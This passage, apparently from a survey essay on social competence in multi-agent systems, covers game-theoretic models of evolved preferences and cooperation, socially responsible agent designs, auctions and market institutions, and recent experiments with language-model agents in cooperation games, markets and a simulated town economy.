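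- Each player sees the others' preferences perfectly, and they play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it.
- Actions vary continuously, as output does, payoffs change smoothly with them, and the equilibrium is not at the edge of the possible actions.
- The population starts with agents of every degree of the disposition, including none, and types with higher true payoffs grow at the expense of the rest.

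Under these conditions, for almost every game and almost every kind of distortion, a player gains from having some degree of the distortion when the opponent has none, so the population never converges to pure payoff maximisers. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, and the exceptions include games in which the players don't affect each other.

The two firms show why the result is so general. Heifetz and colleagues use overconfidence as an example of a disposition. Suppose firm A acts as if the price will be θ higher than it really will. In equilibrium A makes 4 + 2θ/3 and B makes 4 − θ/3, so at θ = 3 they make 6 and 3, as in the table. The effect of a slight bias on A's true payoff π has two parts:

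dπ/dθ = (∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/dθ) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/dθ)

The first part, the direct effect of A's own change, is zero at θ = 0 because A was already at its best response, where a tiny change barely affects its earnings. The second part, the effect of B's reaction, is usually not zero. At θ = 0.3, A makes 4.2 and B makes 3.9. If B had stayed at 4, A would have lost 0.04, but B's small cut adds 0.42, so A earns 16.38.

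The theorem doesn't specify which disposition will help. Depending on the game, it can be altruism or spite, overconfidence or the lack of it. Suppose the firms sell products that go together, so that each unit one firm produces *raises* the other's price by 0.5. Payoff maximisers then each produce 8 units and earn 64. If one firm visibly gives the other's profit a weight of 0.23, it produces 8.5 units, and the other responds by producing slightly more too. The generous firm's profit rises to about 64.3 and the other's to about 66.

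A disposition that survives competition can also leave all the competitors worse off. If both of the original firms are overconfident, a bias of 2.4 is each firm's best reply to a bias of 2.4 in the other. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, compared with 16 for each of two unbiased firms, although customers pay 2.4 per unit instead of 4. Heifetz and colleagues prove that populations converge to a positive bias in a version where each firm's output affects its own price more than it affects the other firm's price.

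They also point out that the same theorem covers delegation. In almost every such game, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own, provided others can see those preferences. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain is in much the same position, and could in principle do better by giving it a goal slightly different from their own.

The theorem leaves out games with only a few separate actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied such games in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, any preference can evolve, and random pairs from one large population play a symmetric two-player game. If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must give the highest payoff that two players using the same strategy can get, which is 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, an agent that prefers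 to match its partner's move can cooperate with its own kind and defect against a visible defector. The overconfident firms did so much worse partly because their model allowed only overconfidence or underconfidence.

The result changes when agents cannot see each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium in the true payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. An unrecognised defector among cooperators gets 5 while the others get 3, so its type spreads. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who switched would lose by it) is stable. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that play in subgroups. When nobody can observe preference types, purely self-interested preferences are globally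 stable in a large set of environments, and locally stable in nearly all standard ones if society forms many subgroups. When types are visible, it finds that preferences that take account of others' payoffs can make self-interest unstable.

Real agents usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Heifetz and colleagues show that dispositions survive in their overconfidence example even if players see each other's bias with some error, as long as the error has an upper limit. They could not extend this to games in general. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a tiny chance of fully seeing the other player's preferences can destabilise an inefficient strict equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if players instead receive an almost uninformative signal, all strict equilibria are stable again, however often they receive it. A designer may therefore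 gain more from one reliable way to reveal an agent's disposition than from frequent but vague signals.

Kindness can survive unseen if kind agents tend to meet each other. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, assume private preferences and matching that may pair like with like more often than chance would. The preference that stands out as stable is a mixture of selfishness and morality:

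(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*)

The first term is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if the other agent acted the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with κ above 0.5 cooperates whatever its partner does. The stable value of κ equals the degree to which agents tend to meet others of their own type. Under purely random matching, κ is 0 and the agent is an ordinary payoff maximiser. An agent built to meet strangers from many designers can't count on meeting its own type much more often than chance.

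### Far-sighted self-interest

A defender of the first position can reply that most cooperation needs no special disposition, only partners who expect to meet again. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without a known last round, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This δ, the discount factor, can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

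3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3.

This threat avoids firm A's credibility problem because, once both players expect permanent defection, defecting is each one's best response. The punisher doesn't need anger to follow through. The two firms could use the same threat to hold their outputs at 3 each if δ is at least about 0.53. Each would earn 18, but at their customers' expense, so whether this is a success for the group depends on whether the group includes the customers.

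The argument holds only under certain conditions, though. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The players must also recognise each other and see what the other did. And under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each player slips on average once in a hundred moves, a pair has only about a 37% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a slip.

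Axelrod's tournaments tested less drastic strategies. In the first, 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random played each other for 200 rounds per match. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, came first. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, whose entrants had seen the first results. It never outscored a partner within a match, because it never defects more often than its partner. It succeeded by getting many partners to cooperate, while programs that tried to exploit each other earned little.

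These victories depended on which other programs took part. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished 24th. In an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton took the top places by entering many programs that recognised one another through a sequence of opening moves, a secret code that a newcomer couldn't guess. Most of these programs sacrificed their own scores to raise those of a chosen few.

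Even when far-sighted self-interest makes cooperation possible, it doesn't determine what kind of cooperation will result. The folk theorem says that patient players can sustain practically any pattern that gives each a higher average payoff than the minimum the other could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1. One player could defect every third round while the other always cooperated, for average payoffs of about 3.7 and 2. If both believe that any departure from this pattern will bring permanent defection, neither will depart.

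In the 1998 panel discussion, Binmore held that societies need conventions because many equilibria exist. He defined a society by the equilibrium that "its historical experience has taught it to operate". This supports the third position as much as the first, since even a patient newcomer has to find out which equilibrium is in use.

Castelfranchi, on the same panel, described two ways to make independent agents serve a group. One is to leave their motives alone and add rewards and punishments, such as a tax on pollution. The other is to build in motives such as sympathy or loyalty to the group. Binmore and colleagues record that he wanted researchers to test by experiment where each works better. The studies discussed next use the second approach.

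### Agents that weigh the group's benefit

*Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents* (Jennings and Campos, 1997) proposes describing systems of agents at a "social level", above the level of an individual agent's goals and knowledge. Its socially responsible agents keep their independence but support the other agents. They follow a principle, quoted in *On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999), that an agent may select an action whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss. Joint benefit combines what the agent gains with what the overall system gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the principle permits cooperating because it lowers a player's payoff by 1 or 2 and raises the other player's by 3 or 4.

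In *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents* (1999), Kalenka and Jennings applied a principle of this kind to agents that unload lorries at a warehouse. They wanted both the individual agent and the whole system to perform well. Their framework distinguishes several attitudes, including helpfulness and cooperativeness. Hogg and Jennings later criticised it for ignoring limits on time and other resources, and for not handling agents that belong to several groups.

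Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, turned the balance into a formula, which they based on John Harsanyi's social welfare function. Agent *i* gives each possible action *a* the score

W_i(*a*) = λ_i u_i(*a*) + λ_soc Σ_{k≠i} u′_k(*a*)

and takes the action with the highest score. Here u_i is the agent's own expected benefit, u′_k is its estimate of agent *k*'s benefit, and the λ's are the weights it gives to itself and to others. An agent with weights of 1 and 0 is goal-rational in the sense used here.

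Giving weight to others' benefit is no substitute for reciprocity, and small changes in the weights can change an agent's behaviour considerably. With weights of 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for its partner, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, even with a partner that always defects. With 0.75 for itself and 0.25 for its partner, it defects against a cooperator (a score of 3.75 instead of 3) and cooperates with a defector (1.25 instead of 1). This is the reverse of tit-for-tat, and it rewards partners for defecting.

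Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, tested five pairs of weights in a simulated park, where six "firebosses" each guarded one region with bulldozers. A fireboss with a fire could ask to borrow another's bulldozer, but asking took time, and the loan left the lender less prepared for a fire of its own. They gave each fireboss one, two or three bulldozers; three was the most any fire required. They averaged the results over 12 runs with two to six fires each, and measured success by how little land burned, both in one agent's region and in the whole park.

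| Type | Weight on self | Weight on others |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 |

When all six agents were of the same type, balanced agents lost the least land across the park, and the agent whose region the researchers tracked also did well. Selfish agents did badly when bulldozers were scarce because they wasted time asking others who never lent anything. Selfless agents granted every request they could but never made one, so they missed available help. They still protected the park better than either selfish type did. When bulldozers were plentiful, the types differed much less.

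Agents with a social tendency did well for the park as a whole but, surprisingly, the tracked agent did very badly when bulldozers were scarce. Hogg and Jennings explain that a bulldozer was then so valuable that these agents asked for one despite their concern for others, and that the others refused because they would lose too much by lending. This explanation doesn't fit the formula easily. With these weights, an agent should ask only if it expects to gain more than three times what the lender loses, and a lender should refuse only if it would lose more than three times what the borrower gains. If both made the same estimates, no lender would refuse a request. Their estimates must have differed widely, or something outside the formula caused the delays.

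Hogg and Jennings then mixed selfish agents into the other groups, so that they made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents. Balanced agents lost more land as the share of selfish agents rose, but selfless agents' losses grew faster. A few selfish agents improved the overall result for a selfless group, because they asked for bulldozers that would otherwise have sat idle. So concern for others did little good unless some agents also asked for what they needed.

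The simulation favors balanced weights, but it compares them with a rather weak version of self-interest. The selfish agents could not lend, and they kept asking when it was obviously pointless. A far-sighted goal-rational agent would have stopped asking, and might have lent a bulldozer today to borrow one tomorrow. The group's best result is also less surprising than it seems, since giving equal weight to everyone's land amounts to telling the agents to save as much of the park as possible. The benefit to an individual region is more interesting.

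Later versions of the agents improved mainly in skill. Hogg and Jennings added a controller that adjusted the weights and the number of other agents considered, depending on the fire and the bulldozers available. In an emergency, for instance, the agent spent less time working out the effects on others. The controller reduced losses for both the individual and the park, in some conditions by almost half. The agents did better still when they learned from past replies which agents to ask for help. A single learning agent among selfish ones gained very little, because none of the others would help.

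Other researchers would let the agent adjust how far its concern extends. Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022) gave each agent an elastic "sense of self" that it could stretch, on rational grounds, to include others. These agents chose the collective benefit over their own in games including the prisoner's dilemma.

### Counting goals instead of benefits

Nuno David, Jaime Sichman and Helder Coelho accept that agents should be responsible towards one another, but reject any principle that balances amounts of benefit. They argue that agents act to achieve particular goals, and that maximising benefit is at most one way of choosing among those goals. For example, a company may buy a newspaper at a loss for prestige, so an agent that decides to help it shouldn't assume that it wants to maximise profit.

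David and colleagues also have practical objections. Calculating everyone's expected benefit takes more computation than an agent with little time can do. An agent with a built-in rule to maximise joint benefit also can't set the rule aside when another goal matters more. And the rule doesn't explain why agents form organisations, which David and colleagues attribute to agents' dependence on one another.

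They propose five principles based on goals. An agent may take an action it knows will lead to one of its own goals. If it depends on another agent for a goal, it may adopt one of that agent's goals in return, as John did when he offered Carol a translation. It may also act on the other agent's belief that an action will help, even if it doesn't share that belief. Out of benevolence, it may adopt another agent's goal that its actions can achieve, or do something simply because another agent wants it to. A responsible agent follows as many of these principles as its resources allow.

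The objection is strongest where agents can't easily compare their benefits. The firebosses all measured success by how much land burned, so they could add up one another's losses, but a firm and its customers, or a person and a robot, have no common unit. It is often easier to find out what another agent is trying to do than how much it values each outcome. However, David and colleagues restrict their principles to cases without conflict, and leave conflicts to a further set of rules. If two regions are on fire and only one bulldozer is free, both firebosses have the same goal, but the agent with the bulldozer still has to judge how much land each would lose without it.

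## The view that rules and institutions can replace social skill

The park's owner could settle who gets the last free bulldozer by auctioning it. If both firebosses have the same budget, the one who expects to lose more land will bid more, and neither has to estimate the other's losses or care about them. Supporters of the fifth position think this approach works in many settings. They want designers to shape the setting in which agents meet, through auctions, contracts or reputation systems, and to leave the agents simple and goal-rational. In this section, success mostly means the group's result, usually measured as the agents' total gain as a share of the most they could have achieved. An agent's own payoff matters too, because a goal-rational agent follows a rule only if doing so raises its payoff.

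### Auctions in which honesty pays

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which goal-rational agents will bring it about. Its standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 10, and the highest of the other bids is *m*. If the bidder wins, it pays *m* whatever its own bid was and gains 10 − *m*, so it should want to win exactly when *m* is below 10. A bid of 10 achieves this. Bidding 12 instead changes the outcome only if *m* is between 10 and 12, and the bidder then wins at a loss. Bidding 8 changes the outcome only if *m* is between 8 and 10, and the bidder then misses a gain. Bidding 10 is therefore a best response whatever the bidder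 believes about the others.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an honest bid of 10 never gains anything. A bid of *b* earns on average

(10 − *b*) × (probability that *b* wins)

and that probability depends on the rivals. Against one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the best bid is 5. Against three such rivals it is 7.5, and against a single rival who is sure to bid 7 it is just over 7. Skill at predicting others pays in a first-price auction and is useless in a second-price one, at least if the bidders don't collude.

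It is harder to design rules that encourage honesty when sellers have private information too. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and it costs the seller 4. To copy the second-price rule, the buyer would pay the seller's stated cost, 4, and the seller would receive the buyer's stated value, 10. Neither could gain by lying, but an outsider would have to supply the other 6. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when it is uncertain whether a buyer and a seller have anything to gain from trading, no rules can at once make honesty the best strategy for both, complete every worthwhile trade, leave both willing to take part and need no outside money.

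Designers can still come close to replacing social skill with rules. *Models for Truthful Online Double Auctions* (Parkes, 2012) describes markets in which buyers and sellers both name prices, and arrive and leave at different times. A trader does best to report its true value or cost, and its true departure time, as soon as it arrives. It can work this out without modelling the other traders or predicting how the auction will develop.

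### Traders with zero intelligence

After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on trading programs, Shyam Sunder taught a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students challenged him to compete against programs they had written, and he and Dan Gode responded with a one-line strategy. It became the basis of a famous experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), which compared human traders with programs that named random prices.

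*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes one of these markets. Six buyers and six sellers could post bids and asks at any time, and they traded when a bid met an ask. Each seller could sell up to six units at rising costs, and nobody knew anyone else's costs or values. A "zero-intelligence" seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and a zero-intelligence buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. These traders had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise anything. They still achieved about 99% of the possible total gain, virtually the same as the students trading by hand.

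The rules of the auction explain this. Suppose two buyers want one item, the first values it at 100 and the second values it less, and each bids a random amount up to its own value. The group loses value whenever the second buyer wins.

| Second buyer's value | Chance that it wins | Loss if it wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5% | 90 | 4.5 |

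Most mistakes lose little value, because the highest bid wins and a buyer who values the item little can't bid high. If a lottery assigned the item instead, the average loss in the last row would be 45. Sunder reports that even with an unlimited number of low-value buyers, efficiency in this kind of auction stays above 75% on average, and that letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81%. Traders also need several chances to agree, since the minimum falls to 50% if a double auction ends after one round.

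The random programs did much worse without the limit that stopped traders from accepting a loss. Gode and Sunder called this limit a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market could impose it. An auctioneer can refuse a bid from someone who doesn't have the money, but can't tell whether a buyer is offering more than the item is worth to them. Traders have to refuse bad deals themselves, so they need some rationality. This is a fair objection to the claim that markets can do without rational traders, but it is weaker against the claim that they can do without *social* skill, since a trader can avoid losses by knowing only its own costs and values.

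A bigger problem for this view is that prices varied much more among random, "zero-intelligence" traders than among people. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for zero-intelligence traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past bids and trades to estimate which offers others would accept, so a little learning about other traders was enough to roughly match people.

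Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, examined why the prices of random, or "zero-intelligence", traders seem to approach the predicted level. Ordinarily, buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first and then leave. The remaining traders can agree only on a narrow range of prices, so the last trades fall near the predicted price even if nobody has learned anything. Brewer and colleagues removed this effect by passing each used opportunity to buy or sell to another participant. Prices still converged among people, but not among random traders. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that random traders' average price can also miss the predicted level when supply and demand are asymmetric.

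Efficiency also doesn't measure how traders share the gains. A seller with a cost of $34 who accepts $40 when others are getting $84 gains $6 instead of $50. The buyer gets the other $44, so the total is the same. A designer who cares about the group's total gains can be satisfied with random traders, but someone choosing a program to trade for them should want one that does better than random.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

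Auctions decide who gets what, but they don't stop agents from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared institutions that might, using language-model agents told to maximise their own points. They used four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
- **Public goods game:** each of three players can keep 1 or contribute it, and every contribution grows to 1.5 and is shared equally among all three.
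- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Undercutting by a dollar is tempting at every price above $2.
- **Trust game:** one player chooses whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if the first invests and the second shares, but the second gets 20 by keeping everything.

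The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Without any institution, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

The institutions changed which choice earned more. In this prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2. Defecting then earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does, so cooperating is always the best response. A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. It publicly commits to cooperate for both players if both hand it their decision, and to defect on a player's behalf if only that player does. A player who hands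 over the decision never does worse than by defecting, and does better if the other player hands over too.

Tewolde and colleagues let the agents propose contracts or mediators and vote on them. They also tested repeated play with the same partner, and a reputation system in which partners changed every round but each could see the other's recent record. A fuller version added the records of past partners. In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated selection process in which users switched to the better-scoring models.

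| Institution | Gain from cooperation | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, simple records | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of these institutions can support full cooperation among goal-rational players, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each. The gap between theory and results was largest for reputation. The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Most models also cooperated little in the first round of the public goods game, which gave later partners a bad record to react to.

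With contracts and mediators, the agents didn't need goodwill, but they still had to understand how these arrangements worked. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating its decision to the mediator was the best choice, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to use the mediator the group had chosen. Selection raised cooperation partly because such models lost ground to more capable ones. The software also enforced every payment automatically, which made the hardest part of any contract easy.

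### When traders know too much

A designer can also choose what agents know about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) found that giving a group of traders more information can leave the group much worse off. Supporters of modelling would expect an agent to do better with more information, and a lone decision-maker can't do worse, since it can ignore what it is told.

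In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit. Each submitted a single price, and the auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. All the traders in a market ran on the same model. The table shows the share of the possible total gain they achieved.

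| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' offers no longer met the sellers' asking prices. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 learns that the buyer values the item at 100, and the buyer learns the seller's cost. The seller asks for 90, the buyer offers 50, and they miss a trade that would have gained them 60 in total. With exact information, sellers running on all ten models tested added larger markups to their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten offered less. When different models traded in the same market, all six combinations still did better with rankings only, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

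These losses depend on the rules of the auction. A trader's own price affected what it paid or received, as in a first-price auction, so it could gain by guessing how far the other side could be pushed. In an auction where honesty is the best strategy, the extra information would give a goal-rational trader no reason to change its price. The traders also had only one attempt, whereas in the markets that Gode and Sunder studied, a seller who had asked for too much could try again.

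Withholding information doesn't always help either. When two agents bartered two kinds of goods, giving them exact values lowered the total gain for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, where good exchanges are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator that proposed exchanges to maximise the total gain, subject to both agents' consent. This produced nearly optimal results in markets where agents negotiating directly had done better with less information.

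### A town where prices stayed put

An institution works only if agents use it. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in charge of a simulated town based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses where they could set prices and wages. The software accounted for every rupee.

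The agents were good at routine transactions, and about 96% of their economic actions succeeded. But when Regmi and colleagues raised tourist arrivals from 0.5 to 6 an hour, the extra money stayed with the businesses. Total revenue rose to 4.62 times its earlier level, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Wages rose only 3%, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the prices of only 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of the money 13 days later. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

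Traders in the double auction could only name prices, whereas agents in the town had 19 possible actions and chose to change a price about 18 times in 28,000. The market's rules could not make up for how rarely agents changed prices. At least 94% of the agents' attempts to start conversations failed, which left them little chance of settling wages by talking, yet they didn't noticeably cut back on these attempts.

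The town is weaker evidence about larger or longer-lived economies. The runs with extra tourists lasted only two simulated weeks, and real employers don't usually revise wages that quickly. The agents ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. Replacing it with another model changed every measured outcome, but removing the agents' memory made no detectable difference.

### Plans for economies of AI agents

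Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto have made the most ambitious recent proposals for institutions of this kind. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade with each other faster than people can supervise. They fear that a crash among these agents could spread to everyone else, as the 2010 flash crash spread among simpler programs. They suggest building partly separate markets, perhaps with their own currency, before such an economy develops unplanned.

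Their main proposal for fairness adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent would get the same amount of currency and bid for shared resources such as computing power. The result is fair if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. In one example, two agents want to book the same holiday accommodation. The agent whose user cares less about it gives way, and the other agent pays it currency to spend on something its user wants more. Reputation systems and verifiable credentials would help agents decide whom to trust.

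Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid better and get more out of what they buy, and that people without agents would need separate protection. An agent must also understand its user well enough to bid sensibly. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect institutions to make social competence unnecessary, since agents would still need to coordinate with others and anticipate their actions. Setting up the institutions would also require cooperation, because no single company or government controls how separate the agents' economy will be from the human one.

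### Rules that need someone to keep them

Rules also need people to follow them. A dishonest auctioneer who sees a bid of 10 in a second-price auction can invent a rival bid of 9.90, so that the winner pays almost the full 10. The contracts in *CoopEval* could list a payment for every possible outcome because the games had so few, but real contracts leave some cases open, and someone has to interpret them later. Critics of the institutional view conclude that rules depend on agents who can understand them, choose to follow them and act against those who break them.

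The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage resources that anyone could overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes an inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where boats had been fighting over the best spots. The fishers listed the spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. A boat that stayed too long would meet the one whose turn it was, so the fishers enforced the rule themselves with little extra effort.

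Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting institutions of this kind tend to share:

1. Clear boundaries define who may use the resource.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
4. The monitors are users or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
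7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. Larger systems are built up from smaller ones in layers.

Several of these features require the social competence that rules and institutions are supposed to replace under the fifth position. Users have to agree on new rules, notice violations and judge how serious they are. Punishing violators can itself be a social dilemma, since everyone benefits but the punisher bears the burden. At Alanya, the rotation solved this problem by giving the job to the person with the most to lose. A well-designed rule can thus reduce the skill and public spirit its users need, but the fishers had to develop this one themselves through years of trial and error.

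In 2012, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis translated the first six features into rules that software agents can follow. They wrote the rules in the event calculus, a logic for describing how events change what is true, including what each agent may and must do. For example, a vote can change how the group shares a resource, and an agent that takes more than its share can move up to a harsher penalty. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. These rules left the agents little to interpret, because a program can check whether an agent took more than its share by comparing two numbers. A rule such as "take only what you need" would require the agents to judge one another's needs.

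## Does social action help when agents cannot perceive each other?

The fishers at Alanya could see when another boat was on their spot, but Barnes and colleagues (2020) studied agents that lack even this information. In their study, which extends *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents* (Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis, 2019), two agents share a small simulated world and neither can tell that the other exists. Barnes and colleagues conclude that goal-rationality is not enough in such a world and that a form of social action helps. Success here means the agent's own payoff and the stability of its behaviour, and the evidence differs for the two.

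### Weber's four types of action

The idea of social action comes from Max Weber. Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, calls an action social if the person takes account of other people's behaviour and acts with it in mind. When two cyclists collide, the collision is like a natural event, but their attempt to avoid each other is social action, and so is the argument afterwards. Weber distinguishes four types by what guides the person:

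- In goal-rational action, a person weighs ends, means and side effects, and uses expectations about objects and other people to reach the chosen ends.
- In value-rational action, a person does something for its own sake, for instance out of duty or honour, whatever the result.
- In affectual action, a person follows an emotion, such as a desire for revenge.
- In traditional action, a person follows a habit formed by long practice.

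Weber meant these as pure types, which real actions usually mix. He placed strictly traditional behaviour at the edge of social action, and often outside it, because much of that behaviour is almost automatic. He treated imitation similarly. Someone who copies a useful technique is responding to a fact they have learned, not to the person they learned it from.

Barnes and colleagues turned Weber's goal-rational and traditional types into algorithms, but neither algorithm matches his description closely. Weber's goal-rational person has expectations about what others will do, and an agent that doesn't know about others can't have any. The study therefore tests a narrower kind of goal-rationality than Weber's.

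### Two stones make a bridge

The test world, called the River Crossing Dilemma, is a grid of 19 × 19 cells with a river down the middle. Each agent has two objects to collect, one on its own side and one across the water. Stones lie on both banks, and two stones dropped in the same part of the river make a bridge that either agent can use. An agent that steps into the water drowns. Its payoff is

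*p* = *r*/2 − 0.1 × *s*(*s* + 1)/2 − *f*

where *r* is the number of its objects it has collected, *s* is the number of stones it has put in the river, and *f* is 1 if it drowned and 0 if not. One stone costs 0.1 and two cost 0.3. An agent that collects the nearby object and stops gets 0.5, and an agent that builds the whole bridge itself and collects both objects gets 0.7.

The next table shows one agent's payoff for each combination of stones, assuming the agent collects the nearby object and crosses if there is a bridge. The table comes from Barnes's doctoral thesis, *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems* (2021), which analyses the same experiments in more detail.

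| | Other places 0 | Other places 1 | Other places 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent places 0** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Agent places 1** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent places 2** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

(The 2020 paper prints 0 and −0.1 for the cases without a bridge, which leaves out the nearby object. The best responses are the same.)

An agent's best response is to place two stones if the other places none, one if the other places one, and none if the other places two. The game therefore has three equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, each agent places one stone and gets 0.9. In the other two, one agent builds the whole bridge and gets 0.7, while the other crosses without placing a stone and gets 1.0. Sharing the work gives the pair a slightly higher total, 1.8 instead of 1.7.

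So sharing is a best response here, unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it requires no concern for the other agent. The difficulty is which equilibrium the agents reach. Placing two stones yields 0.7 whatever the other does. Placing one yields 0.9 if the other places at least one, and 0.4 if it places none. If *h* is the chance that the other helps, one stone is better than two only when

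0.4 + 0.5*h* > 0.7

which means that *h* must be above 0.6. A convention could justify that much confidence, but these agents have no idea that there is anyone to share with.

Although the agents cannot perceive each other, each can sense whether there is a half-built bridge in the river, but not who started it. This doesn't determine who should finish it. An agent that has placed the first stone loses only another 0.2 by placing the second and gains 0.5 by crossing, so it is better off finishing the bridge alone than giving up. A partner that waits may therefore get across without placing a stone.

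### Breeding goal-rational and traditional agents

Each agent uses a small neural network that takes in its immediate situation, such as whether it is carrying a stone, to decide whether to approach, ignore or avoid stones, water and the objects it collects. Barnes and colleagues bred a population of 25 networks for each agent rather than having the agent learn during its lifetime. In every generation, the program picked three networks at random, gave each 500 moves in the world, and replaced the worst with a slightly mutated offspring of the other two. Barnes and colleagues call this goal-rational because it favours whatever earns the highest payoff.

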